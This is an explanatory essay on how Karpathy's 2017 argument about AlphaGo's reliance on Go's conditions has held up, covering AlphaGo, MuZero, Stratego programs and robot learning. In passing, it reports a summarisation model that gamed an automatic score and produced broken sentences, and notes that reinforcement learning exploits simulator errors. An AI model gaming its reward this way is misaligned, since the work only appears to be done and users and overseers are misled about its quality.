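# Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay "AlphaGo, in context" and how it has held up

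## What did Karpathy argue about AlphaGo in 2017?

The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy published "AlphaGo, in context" in May 2017. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had just beaten the strongest human players. Karpathy argued that it relied on conditions that Go offers but most real problems lack.

Karpathy was a research scientist at OpenAI, which he had helped found in 2015, when he wrote the essay. A month later he left to direct artificial intelligence at the carmaker Tesla. OpenAI's competitor DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, developed AlphaGo. In October 2015 the program beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then first in the world rankings, 3–0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, lists all three results. Before the Fan Hui match,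 many researchers had expected a win over any professional to be at least ten years away.

### How AlphaGo worked

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more territory at the end wins. A computer could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to its end, but a position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150, so there are roughly 10^360 lines, too many to search. Chess programs got around a similar problem by looking a limited number of moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a formula. For Go, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody has found a formula for territory that is quick enough to use during a game.

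DeepMind's engineers had neural networks learn the judgement instead. One kind of network was a policy, which gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. Another was a value function, which estimates how well things will turn out from that situation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained both.

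DeepMind first trained a policy network to imitate strong players by predicting their moves in 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on an online Go server. The network predicted 57% of moves correctly on positions held back from training, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

The next stage trained the policy network to win games rather than predict human moves. It used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero before the end of the game. The network played against earlier versions of itself (self-play). After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves slightly more probable and the loser's slightly less. Training took 1.28 million games and one day on 50 graphics processors. The improved policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation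 policy. Without lookahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time.

Training the value network was harder. When the team used the human games, the network memorised each game's result, because successive positions differ by one stone and share a result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on others. The team then had the improved policy play 30 million new games against itself, and trained the value network on one position from each. The network was then almost as accurate on new positions as on those it had trained on, with errors of 0.234 and 0.226.

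During a match AlphaGo combined the networks with tree search, which means looking ahead by trying out sequences of actions in a model before acting. It used a kind called Monte Carlo tree search. The program runs many simulations from the current position, and at each step of a simulation it follows the move *a* in position *s* with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where u(s,a) is proportional to P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a)).

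Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, on a scale from −1 to +1. P is the probability that the policy network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term gives a bonus to moves with a high P that the search has rarely tried.

For example, if the constant of proportionality is 1, a move A with Q = 0.50, P = 0.40 and nine visits has a total of 0.50 + 0.40/10 = 0.54. Move B has a lower average, Q = 0.45, and a lower probability, P = 0.30, but only one visit, so its total is 0.45 + 0.30/2 = 0.60 and the search tries it next. If B's average stays at 0.45 over two more visits, its total falls to 0.45 + 0.30/4 = 0.525 and the search returns to A. In the full program, the multiplier was 5 times the square root of the total visits to all moves from that position, so a move's bonus slowly grows while the search visits other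 moves.

When a simulation reaches a position at the edge of the tree, the value network estimates the position's value, and a fast, crude policy plays the game out to the end. AlphaGo averages the two results with equal weight. For example, an estimate of 0.2 and a playout that ends in a win (+1) give 0.6. The program then uses that number to update the Q of every move along the path. When time is up, it plays the move with the most visits, because a few outliers distort a visit count less than they distort an average.

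The search used the imitation policy for P, rather than the stronger policy from self-play, because AlphaGo played better that way. Silver and colleagues suspected the reason was that humans consider a varied set of good moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single move. Human games therefore shaped AlphaGo's play up to the final choice of move. This was the version that beat Fan Hui. By the time of the Ke Jie match, more of the training came from self-play.

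### What the essay claimed

This summary is based on a description of the essay's topic and a short excerpt, not its full text. Karpathy argued that AlphaGo combined standard techniques, was narrow, and depended on features of Go that are rare elsewhere. Those features included the absence of chance, a full view of the board, a perfect simulator and a clear reward.

Karpathy's claim about standard techniques has held up well among specialists. Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, goes through the same components in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) and calls them "fairly standard pieces", most of them familiar to students on the course. The 2016 paper's references also show that Go programs had used Monte Carlo tree search for about a decade and that the learning rule for self-play dates from 1992. AlphaGo was new in how it combined these techniques, in its scale, and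 in having the first value function for Go that worked.

AlphaGo was narrow even within Go. White receives extra points, called komi, for moving second, and DeepMind trained the value network for a komi of exactly 7.5. To test AlphaGo in handicap games, the team used a non-standard handicap system that kept komi at 7.5.

Neither claim settles much on its own. Standard techniques are general, so a reader could expect them to work on other problems. If they do not, the reason must lie in the problems themselves, so Karpathy's argument depends mostly on the conditions.

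### Go's convenient conditions

Seven features of Go make learning easier.

**Go involves no chance.** Playing a given move in a given position always produces the same new position. A share bought on Monday, by contrast, may gain or lose value by Friday, so a planner has to weigh the possible outcomes. This is probably the least important of the seven, since a program trained by self-play had reached the level of human experts at backgammon, which uses dice, by the mid-1990s.

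**Go has no hidden information.** Both players see every stone, whereas a doctor has to infer a disease from symptoms and test results. Noam Brown, who built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that most strategic interactions in the real world involve hidden information. Brown's program Libratus had already beaten four professionals at two-player poker in January 2017, so hidden cards were not an absolute barrier even when Karpathy wrote. But Libratus used a different method from AlphaGo's.

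Go has a **perfect simulator**, a program that computes the exact result of any action, because the rules determine what every move leads to. AlphaGo used it to produce millions of training games and to look ahead during a match. A robot arm learning to screw the cap onto a bottle has no perfect simulator. Chelsea Finn, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that simulations supply the basic physics but miss the details of surfaces in contact, so the arm also needs practice in the real world. At one minute per attempt, 30 million attempts would take a single arm 57 years of nonstop practice.

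**Go has a clear score that is quick to compute.** At the end of a game, a computer counts the board, and the result is beyond dispute. There is no agreed formula for scoring a self-driving car, which should arrive promptly, obey the law and weigh human lives properly in an emergency. However, *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) points out that the reward in Go comes only at the end, so the learner has to work out which of its moves deserved the credit.

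A Go player has at most 362 separate moves to choose from, the 361 points and a pass, and a network can give each one a probability. A robot arm moves several joints at once, and the force in each can take any value within a range, so its possible actions can't all be listed.

**Go games are short.** A game ends after a few hundred moves at most, and the next one starts from an empty board. A company that builds a factory may wait ten years to learn whether it was a good idea, and it cannot put the market back as it was and try again.

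**Go programs had many human games to copy.** One server held 160,000 usable games. Businesses mostly keep their negotiations private, so a program learning to negotiate would have no comparable archive to start from.

AlphaGo's training gives some idea of which conditions mattered most. There were too few human games to train the value network, so DeepMind used the simulator and automatic scoring to generate 30 million new ones. Without the simulator, the program could not have tried a new move and seen what followed, no matter how many recorded games it had. AlphaGo Zero later trained without human games, and MuZero without being given the rules.

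### Similar arguments in 2018

In 2018 three other writers published arguments close to Karpathy's, each with a different quarrel in mind.

Andrey Kurenkov, a graduate student at Stanford, gave the most similar list. In The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw* (2018), he called Go perhaps "the hardest easy problem" because it is deterministic, discrete, fully observable, quick to simulate and easy to score, and only the huge number of possible moves makes it difficult. He also listed it as "single-agent", although Go has two players. He mainly objected to having programs learn every task from reward alone. People learning a new game read the rules and ask for advice, and he wanted programs to get the same help. His criticism applies less to the original AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, than to its successors.

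Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google and had experience getting these methods to run, reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) that a leading program needed about 83 hours of play to match typical human scores on Atari video games that most people pick up in minutes. Even on the toy task of balancing a pendulum, three of ten training runs failed, although the runs differed only in their random starting point. Rewards also caused problems. When researchers at Salesforce trained a program to write summaries that would score well on an automatic measure of quality, it got the best score of any model they tried but produced strings of broken sentences. Irpan also quoted an online comment Karpathy had made while at OpenAI, that ordinary supervised learning wants to work whereas reinforcement learning "must be forced to work".

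Irpan used the success stories to list properties that help, including nearly unlimited experience, the ability to use self-play, and a reward that a program cannot game. He wrote that none is strictly required, but the more of them a problem has, the better. This makes Karpathy's conditions a matter of degree. Irpan also thought progress could plausibly come from learned models of the world, learned reward functions, and using reinforcement learning to refine systems first trained by imitation.

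In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) objected to DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero had started from a blank slate. Its programmers had built in the tree search, the rules and a network structure suited to the board. He argued that success at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi shows that this machinery suits two-player games with perfect information and no chance, but that it may not work for other games, let alone for thinking in general. Marcus is plainly right about the built-in search. His further claim that harder problems will each need their own innate machinery is more speculative, and he himself called the positive half of his case the weaker one.

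### DeepMind's more hopeful view

DeepMind's researchers knew the conditions. The methods section of the 2016 paper restricts the approach to two-player games without chance in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Yet Silver and colleagues ended by expressing hope for human-level performance in other domains that had seemed intractable. They offered as a precedent Monte Carlo tree search, which had also become known for its success in Go and had since spread to scheduling and to planning problems, including some with hidden information.

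Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced AlphaGo's retirement from competition in *AlphaGo's next move* on 27 May 2017, the day of its last game against Ke Jie. Its team would move on to general algorithms that might one day help scientists find cures, save energy or invent materials. Protein folding was one candidate for this work. Chemists know the rules roughly well enough to assess a given shape, but there are far too many shapes to check, a difficulty much like that of Go.

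Someone who picks protein folding as an example because it resembles a game accepts that the resemblance matters. The two sides still disagree about how many valuable problems already have Go's conditions, and how many can be engineered to have them.

### Two readings to test

Karpathy's argument can be taken strongly, to mean that methods from games will not work on real problems, or weakly, to mean that they will not work until something replaces the conditions those problems lack. Irpan's list fits the weak reading. Marcus leans towards the strong one, at least for the methods that existed in 2018.

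The essay sets no dates, so it has no deadline by which to judge it right or wrong, but evidence can still count for or against it. One clear success on a practical problem by a method descended from AlphaGo would refute the strong reading. Refuting the weak reading would require a method that succeeds where a condition is missing and nothing replaces it.

The weak reading also carries a risk, because a determined defender could find a "replacement" behind any success after the fact. To prevent this, the replacement must be something definite that engineers built or found, such as a neural network trained to predict what the rules would have produced, or an automatic check used in place of the final score. Removing it should also visibly reduce performance.

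## Did later game programs still need Go's convenient conditions?

Between 2017 and 2026, researchers built game programs that didn't need most of Go's convenient conditions. The simulator and the automatic score were the hardest to do without. Even programs that plan without knowing the rules have practised on huge numbers of games, and a computer ran and scored every one.

### Human games

In October 2017, five months after Karpathy's essay, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that for some problems human knowledge is "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable".

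AlphaGo Zero begins with random moves. A single neural network looks at the board and outputs both a probability for each move and a prediction of the winner. Before every move of a practice game, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations guided by that network. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so training adjusts the network to match the search, and the improved network makes the next searches better still. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the quantity that training minimises as

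l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1) and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move a, π(a) is the probability the search assigns, based on how often it visited the move, and p(a) is the network's own probability. The last term discourages large weights in the network. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.10 and the search gives it 0.60, training raises the network's probability.

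After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. That score overstates the benefit of dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it had the same algorithm and network design but also used human games and hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat it 89–11. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design only to predict human moves. It predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

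Go programs therefore don't need human games, but AlphaGo Zero replaced them with simulated games. Its three-day training run used about 30 times as many games as the human archive behind the original AlphaGo. It also used the rules to look ahead during a match. The larger version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with this search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

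AlphaZero followed within months. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero as a generic version of the same method that also plays chess and shogi. Until then, the best chess programs had needed extensive chess-specific tuning. AlphaZero made the method more general, but chess and shogi share Go's other conditions, so its results could not show whether those conditions matter.

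### Known rules

AlphaZero used the rules in three places during a search: to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of a game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three with a learned model, a neural network trained to predict what planning needs. They called the program MuZero. Its model has three parts:

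s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns the program's observations o, such as recent board positions or screen images, into an array of numbers called a hidden state, s⁰. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and outputs a policy p and a value v.

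MuZero only has to predict rewards, values and good moves, so its hidden states don't have to resemble the board or the screen. Many earlier learned models were trained to predict every pixel of the next image, including details that don't affect the choice of action.

Suppose MuZero is playing the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man and the search tries "left" for the first time. From the current hidden state, g predicts a reward of 10 points and a new hidden state, and f gives that state a value of 200. MuZero discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so its first estimate for "left" is 10 + 0.997 × 200 = 209.4. The next simulation through "left" goes one action deeper, to "up", where the model predicts no reward and a value of 250. That gives 10 + 0.997² × 250 = 258.5, and the average for "left" rises to about 234. The real game does not advance during the search. When the search ends,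 MuZero chooses an action according to the visit counts, as AlphaGo Zero does in training, and sends it to the game.

To train the model, MuZero picks a moment t in a recorded game and computes the hidden state. It then applies g five times, using the actions it really took, and compares each prediction with the record. The total error is

lₜ = Σ [lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖², summed over k = 0 to 5.

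The three terms measure errors in reward, value and policy. The reward target u is the reward the game gave, and the policy target π comes from the search. In board games, the value target z is the final result, and there is no reward term because the game gives no points before the end. In Atari games, z is the sum of the discounted rewards over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what follows. MuZero can therefore learn from a long game before it ends, which relaxes Go's condition of short games.

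In Go, MuZero slightly surpassed AlphaZero, although AlphaZero was given the rules and had a larger network. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, counting random play as 0%. The best earlier program, R2D2, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it on 42 of the 57 games. But MuZero scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753. A player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, so even though the game has a clear score, random attempts give the program almost nothing to learn from.

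### What MuZero kept

AlphaZero used the simulator for both practice and planning, and MuZero replaced it with a learned model only for planning. In every practice game, MuZero still sent its moves to the real game program, which returned the exact next position and score. The program also supplied the legal moves at the start of each search.

MuZero practiced an enormous amount. For each board game, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1,000 of Google's AI chips to play games and only 16 to train the network on them. For each Atari game, MuZero played 20 billion frames in 12 hours, equal to more than ten years of play at normal speed. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, searched old games again with the newest network. It needed only 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play, and still reached a median of 731% of the human score. A physical machine could manage 39 days of practice,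 so a learned model makes the simulator less necessary, provided something can score the attempts.

Removing the learned model also hurt performance, at least in Ms. Pac-Man. When the researchers replaced MuZero's training with a standard method that uses no model and no search, but kept the network size and amount of training the same, the program learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

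### Where the learned model goes wrong

MuZero trained in Go with about 0.1 seconds of search per move. When the researchers gave it up to 10 seconds, it kept improving and did as well as AlphaZero, which used the real rules. In Atari, longer search helped much less, and the gains stopped at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that the Atari model was less accurate. Atari games may also need less planning, since MuZero played them well even when it followed its policy without searching.

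To examine MuZero's model, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained small versions of the program on 9-by-9 Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, and three Atari games, and added a network that turns hidden states back into pictures. In the board games, the pictures stayed accurate for several imagined moves but had blurred by the twentieth. The Atari pictures became inaccurate sooner, especially for small moving objects. The ball in Breakout and the outlines of the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man could vanish.

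The search can tolerate many of these errors because it averages a large number of value estimates. In Go, some estimates were too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancelled out. Performance in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, while in Go and Gomoku it continued to rise. The fall favours the explanation that the model was inaccurate, because extra search would have been harmless if Atari games merely needed little planning. However, these networks were far smaller than DeepMind's.

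Guei and colleagues also found larger errors in positions from early in training that the program rarely reached later on. A learned model is most reliable in situations like those it was trained on, which is a drawback where the most important situations are rare or dangerous to practise.

### Chance and continuous actions

The 2019 version of MuZero could not represent chance properly, because its dynamics function gives one next state for each action, whereas a die roll has six possible results. Schrittwieser and colleagues left this to future work. Continuous actions cause a different problem, because the search keeps a visit count and a probability for every action. A program can avoid this by sampling a limited number of actions and searching only among those.

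In 2021, DeepMind published two extensions of MuZero, Stochastic MuZero for chance and Sampled MuZero for complex action spaces. Guei and colleagues list both among the ways learned models have taken MuZero beyond board games, and describe Sampled MuZero as an extension to physics-based simulations. Even when its actions are continuous, a program can still practice easily in a simulation.

### Hidden information

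Hidden information is harder to handle because it changes what a good move is. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A player can advance a weak piece as though it were strong, but the bluff is believable only if that player also advances strong pieces often enough. The value of the move therefore depends on what the player would have done with other pieces, which the board doesn't show. Good players also have to vary their choices at random, or opponents will learn to infer their pieces from their moves.

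Poker programs such as Libratus handled hidden information with methods that need more computation the more information is hidden. A player in Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, while Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces.

DeepMind's 2022 Stratego program, DeepNash, learned by self-play and aimed for a Nash equilibrium, which Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes as a strategy that an opponent cannot exploit. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) announced in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* that AI had mastered the game. According to *Stratego Master*, DeepNash won 84% of its games against human experts on the online platform Gravon and ranked third there. That is expert play, but it was too early to call it mastery. DeepNash did no lookahead because DeepMind could not make search work with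 so many possible arrangements, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026).

A university team solved that problem with a program called Ataraxos. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in the program, which did not adapt to him.

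Ataraxos learned its policy and value function from 163 million games against itself. In games with hidden information, self-play tends to cycle, as each strategy is replaced by one that beats it. To prevent this, the team allowed large policy changes early in training and small ones later. At the same time, it gradually reduced a penalty that keeps the policy from settling too soon on a few moves.

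The team then trained a second network, the belief network, to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. During a match, Ataraxos uses it to sample plausible arrangements of the enemy pieces. It tries each candidate move in those arrangements, plays on for up to 40 moves, and estimates how well each move turns out. It then shifts its policy towards the better moves and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. This took about 1.3 seconds per move. Deeper searches with more playouts made the program stronger.

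The belief network does replace a full view of the board, but it learned from complete information. In self-play the program controls both sides, so the network can be trained on the true identity of every hidden piece. Someone training a program to negotiate would often lack the equivalent information, because the other side may never reveal the lowest price it would have accepted.

Ataraxos also depended on a simulator that the team wrote to run millions of board updates per second, which helped keep the cost of training to a few thousand dollars. The team estimates that DeepNash's training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and in *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game where two players team up against a third. Both begin with a random deal, so the techniques also worked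 in games that involve chance. The researchers conclude that practical uses are within reach for problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed", a condition close to Karpathy's.

### Uses outside games

DeepMind also applied these methods outside games. Dean lists several results, including one in which the MuZero approach improved rate control for YouTube's video compression by about 4%. Rate control means deciding how many bits to spend on each part of a video. This is a practical problem, and MuZero descends from AlphaGo, so the result refutes the strong reading of Karpathy's argument, which is that methods from games will not work on real problems.

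Video compression does not refute the weak reading, because it offers both a simulator and a score. Engineers can run the compression software on a stored video as often as they like and see exactly what any choice of settings produces. A computer can count the bits and measure how far the compressed picture differs from the original. The score is a little less clean than in Go, since a numerical measure of picture quality only approximates what viewers notice.

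AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), worked on a problem even closer to Go. The obvious method for multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found one that takes seven. Algebra determines exactly what each step of a proposed method does, and a computer can check that the final answer is right and count the multiplications.

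AlphaDev looks for faster sorting routines. A computer can run a candidate routine, check its output and time it. A routine that sorts three distinct items has only six possible input orders to test. Dean puts the gains from AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and similar specialised programs at 5–30%. These programs worked on problems that were valuable and hard for people, but the problems had exact rules and candidate solutions could be tested with little computation.

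In 2017, DeepMind named protein folding as a candidate for AlphaGo's methods. DeepMind's later program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but in Dean's view its ideas do not seem to come from AlphaGo, despite the name.

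## How much of AlphaGo's method has worked on robots?

Real robots have successfully learned tasks by imitating people and by reinforcement learning guided by a value function, two parts of AlphaGo's method. But robots practise far less than AlphaGo did, and people still have to supply much of what AlphaGo got automatically from the rules of Go.

### Picking an item from a shelf

From 2015 to 2017, Amazon held the Amazon Picking Challenge, an annual contest for robots that take products off a warehouse shelf. Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*, surveyed the 26 teams that entered in 2015. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) describes the 2016 rules, under which a robot had 15 minutes to move 12 items from the shelf to a container without human help. The 39 possible products included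 books, clothes and objects in reflective packaging.

That allows about 75 seconds per item, so the task shares Go's condition of short games. The other conditions are missing or much weaker.

No simulator is perfect. The contest's metal and cardboard shelf differed significantly from its geometric model, so a movement that was safe in the model could knock the gripper against the edge of a bin. Soft items change shape when the robot touches them. Chance also plays a part, because a grip that held last time may slip the next. Some information is hidden, since items at the front cover those behind and a camera can't show where the weight lies inside a packet.

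The arm can approach an item from any angle, so its possible actions don't divide into separate moves. Giacaglia reports in *Machine Learning and Robotics* that most teams simplified the choice by using suction. A suction cup needs one good spot instead of a place for every finger. A program can then score a limited number of candidate spots, much as Sampled MuZero searches among a sample of actions.

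Warehouse work has no simple score like the contest's points. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) explains why failures are hard to compare. If the item stays in its container undamaged, the robot can try again. If it falls on the floor, a person may have to fetch it, and if it breaks, the company has to replace it. People may also have to check the results. For *Stow* (2025), a study of a robot that puts items into fabric shelves, people classified the outcomes of 100,000 attempts by hand, and one of their categories was a subjective catch-all for problems such as an item sticking out of its bin.

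Human examples are scarce too. Warehouse workers pick items all day, but a video of a hand does not contain the commands a robot arm with a suction cup would need to do the same thing.

### The cost of practice

At one minute per attempt, one robot would need 57 years to make 30 million attempts, the number of games used to train AlphaGo's value network, but 100 robots would need only about seven months.

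The seven-month figure leaves out resets and breakage. A computer clears a Go board instantly, but someone has to put the item back on the shelf. If that took another minute per attempt, the 100 robots would need 14 months. If one attempt in a thousand broke something, the robots would break 30,000 items. A new gripper might then make much of the practice obsolete.

According to Giacaglia, seven robot arms at Google made about 580,000 attempts to grasp objects over four months, and the resulting policy succeeded in 96% of 700 trials with unfamiliar objects. AlphaGo's value network was trained on 30 million games, so reinforcement learning can work on a physical robot with about 2% as many attempts. But grasping is about the easiest case, because an attempt takes seconds and it is easy to check whether the gripper is holding something. At Google's pace, 30 million attempts would have taken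 the seven arms about 17 years.

Practice costs much less if the robot is already doing useful work. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) starts from a model trained on past production records to predict whether a pick will succeed. The program adjusts a promising pick to raise its predicted chance of success, and the researchers tested it over two million picks in work cells resembling Amazon's. This solves the problem of costly practice only for robots that are already good enough to use.

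### Practising in simulation

The other way to reduce training on physical robots is sim-to-real transfer, which trains a robot's policy in simulation and then runs it on the physical robot. Its weakness is that reinforcement learning exploits whatever works in the simulator, including its errors.

A common remedy is domain randomisation. Engineers vary the simulator's physics during training so that the policy cannot rely on any one version of it. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

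J(π) = E[R(π, e)], with e drawn at random from p(e).

Here e is a set of physical quantities such as friction, mass and camera position, p(e) is the range the engineers choose for them, and R is the total reward the policy earns under those conditions.

Suppose a gentle grip succeeds 100% of the time when friction is 0.6 but only 20% of the time when it is 0.3, while a firm grip succeeds 90% of the time at both. If the simulator always uses 0.6, training favours the gentle grip. If it uses each value half the time, the gentle grip averages 60% and the firm grip 90%, so training favours the firm grip. The robot then succeeds slightly less often at 0.6 but much more often at 0.3.

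Randomisation also helps robots cope with wear. *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* (atomsfrontier, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid whose ankle bushing has lost 0.2 mm after 1,200 hours of use. If the simulator varied enough during training, the worn ankle falls within the range of conditions the robot was trained on.

Another advantage of a simulator is that it holds the exact state of everything in the scene. *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of Stanford course notes, describes a method that gives the value function this full information during training but gives the policy only what the real robot's sensors would measure. This can make the value function more accurate, and the robot doesn't need the value function after training. Ataraxos's belief network similarly used complete information during training.

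Training in simulation has worked well for picking up objects. Researchers at Berkeley built a dataset of more than 1,000 objects and trained their software in simulation. According to Giacaglia, their robots could then, 98% of the time, lift real objects and shake them in mid-air without dropping them.

But randomisation only covers the kinds of variation engineers thought to include. If a simulator treats cloth as a stiff sheet, varying the friction won't teach a robot how a sleeve falls. Engineers can narrow the gap by first measuring the real scene, then choosing the value of e that makes the simulator best match the measurements. The Stanford notes call the full cycle Real2Sim2Real.

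### Demonstrations first, then practice

The company Physical Intelligence improved a robot model with reinforcement learning on real robots, without a simulator. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes this vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "make me an espresso" and outputs movements for two robot arms.

Training begins much as AlphaGo's did, with human examples. The company started with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, then added demonstrations of the task it wanted the robot to learn. After that the robot practised. During some attempts an expert watched and took over by remote control when something went wrong. People also judged whether each attempt had succeeded, which determined the reward:

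- 0 at the last step of a successful attempt
- −C at the last step of a failed one, where C is a large number
- −1 at every other step

The value of a situation is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left until success. Amin and colleagues trained a value function V to predict this, and used it to calculate how much better or worse a movement turned out than expected, which they call its advantage:

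A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ).

Here r is the reward at each step, o is what the robot observes, and n is the number of steps the calculation looks ahead in the recording. Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take another 400 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of schedule. If a sleeve slips and the prediction becomes 420 instead, the advantage is −50 − 420 + 400 = −70.

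The training procedure labels each recorded action as positive if its advantage is above a threshold and negative otherwise, except that human corrections are always positive. The policy then learns to reproduce every action given its label. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that did better than expected. Amin and colleagues also tried PPO, a standard method closer to the one AlphaGo used in self-play, on the same laundry data. The robot completed far fewer items per hour with PPO than with the labeling method.

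The final model succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, making a double espresso and most stages of assembling a cardboard box. It did less well on a test with more varied laundry, which was scored on a button-up shirt. Practice on the robot more than doubled successful attempts per hour for the varied laundry and the espresso, and roughly halved the failures. In one run, the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Most failures in box assembly happened because the robot exceeded the ten-minute time limit.

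The robots practised far less than AlphaGo. For the T-shirts and shorts, they made two rounds of 300 attempts, about one attempt for every 50,000 of AlphaGo's 30 million games. This was enough because the model had already learned most of the task from demonstrations, and practice mainly made it faster. In another experiment, the robot tended to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts, without human corrections, raised its success rate to 97%.

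Like AlphaGo, π*0.6 uses an imitation stage, a value function and reinforcement learning. It has no opponent, so it does not use self-play, and it chooses movements without tree search. People replaced two of Go's conditions by providing the demonstrations and judging the results. They also reset the scene between attempts, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the system is not fully autonomous.

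On the weak reading of Karpathy's argument, performance should fall when engineers remove such a replacement. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a test of this kind that Figure, a humanoid robot maker, ran for its Helix 2.5 model. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They completed 56% of the trials, while a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. Human examples mattered less in Go, where AlphaGo Zero could replace them with millions of simulated games.

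Demonstrations would be more useful if those collected on one robot could be used to train another. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a newer model folded laundry on a robot for which the company had no folding data. The company says it is seeing the first signs of this ability to recombine skills.

### Warehouses and homes in late 2026

Amazon had more than a million robots by October 2026, but only several thousand arms that could pick up products or packages, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). Most of the others move things around. A robot that carries a whole shelf to a worker doesn't have to grip a shampoo bottle, so Amazon first automated moving things, where the conditions were more convenient.

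A model trained on records of real picks raised the success rate of Amazon's Robin arm, which picks up packages, from 92.28% to 93.73%, cutting failures by almost a fifth. Picking single products from crowded shelves is harder, and each failure can send the whole shelf on another trip. In early 2025, Amazon's Vulcan robot succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9%. It also passed about 19.4% of requests to people because it could not plan a pick. Together, these figures suggest that Vulcan completed roughly 73% of requests.

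Amazon planned to more than double its number of robot arms in 2026, so it evidently finds them worth having. But by February 2026 it had stopped using Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms that it had announced in October 2025, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025).

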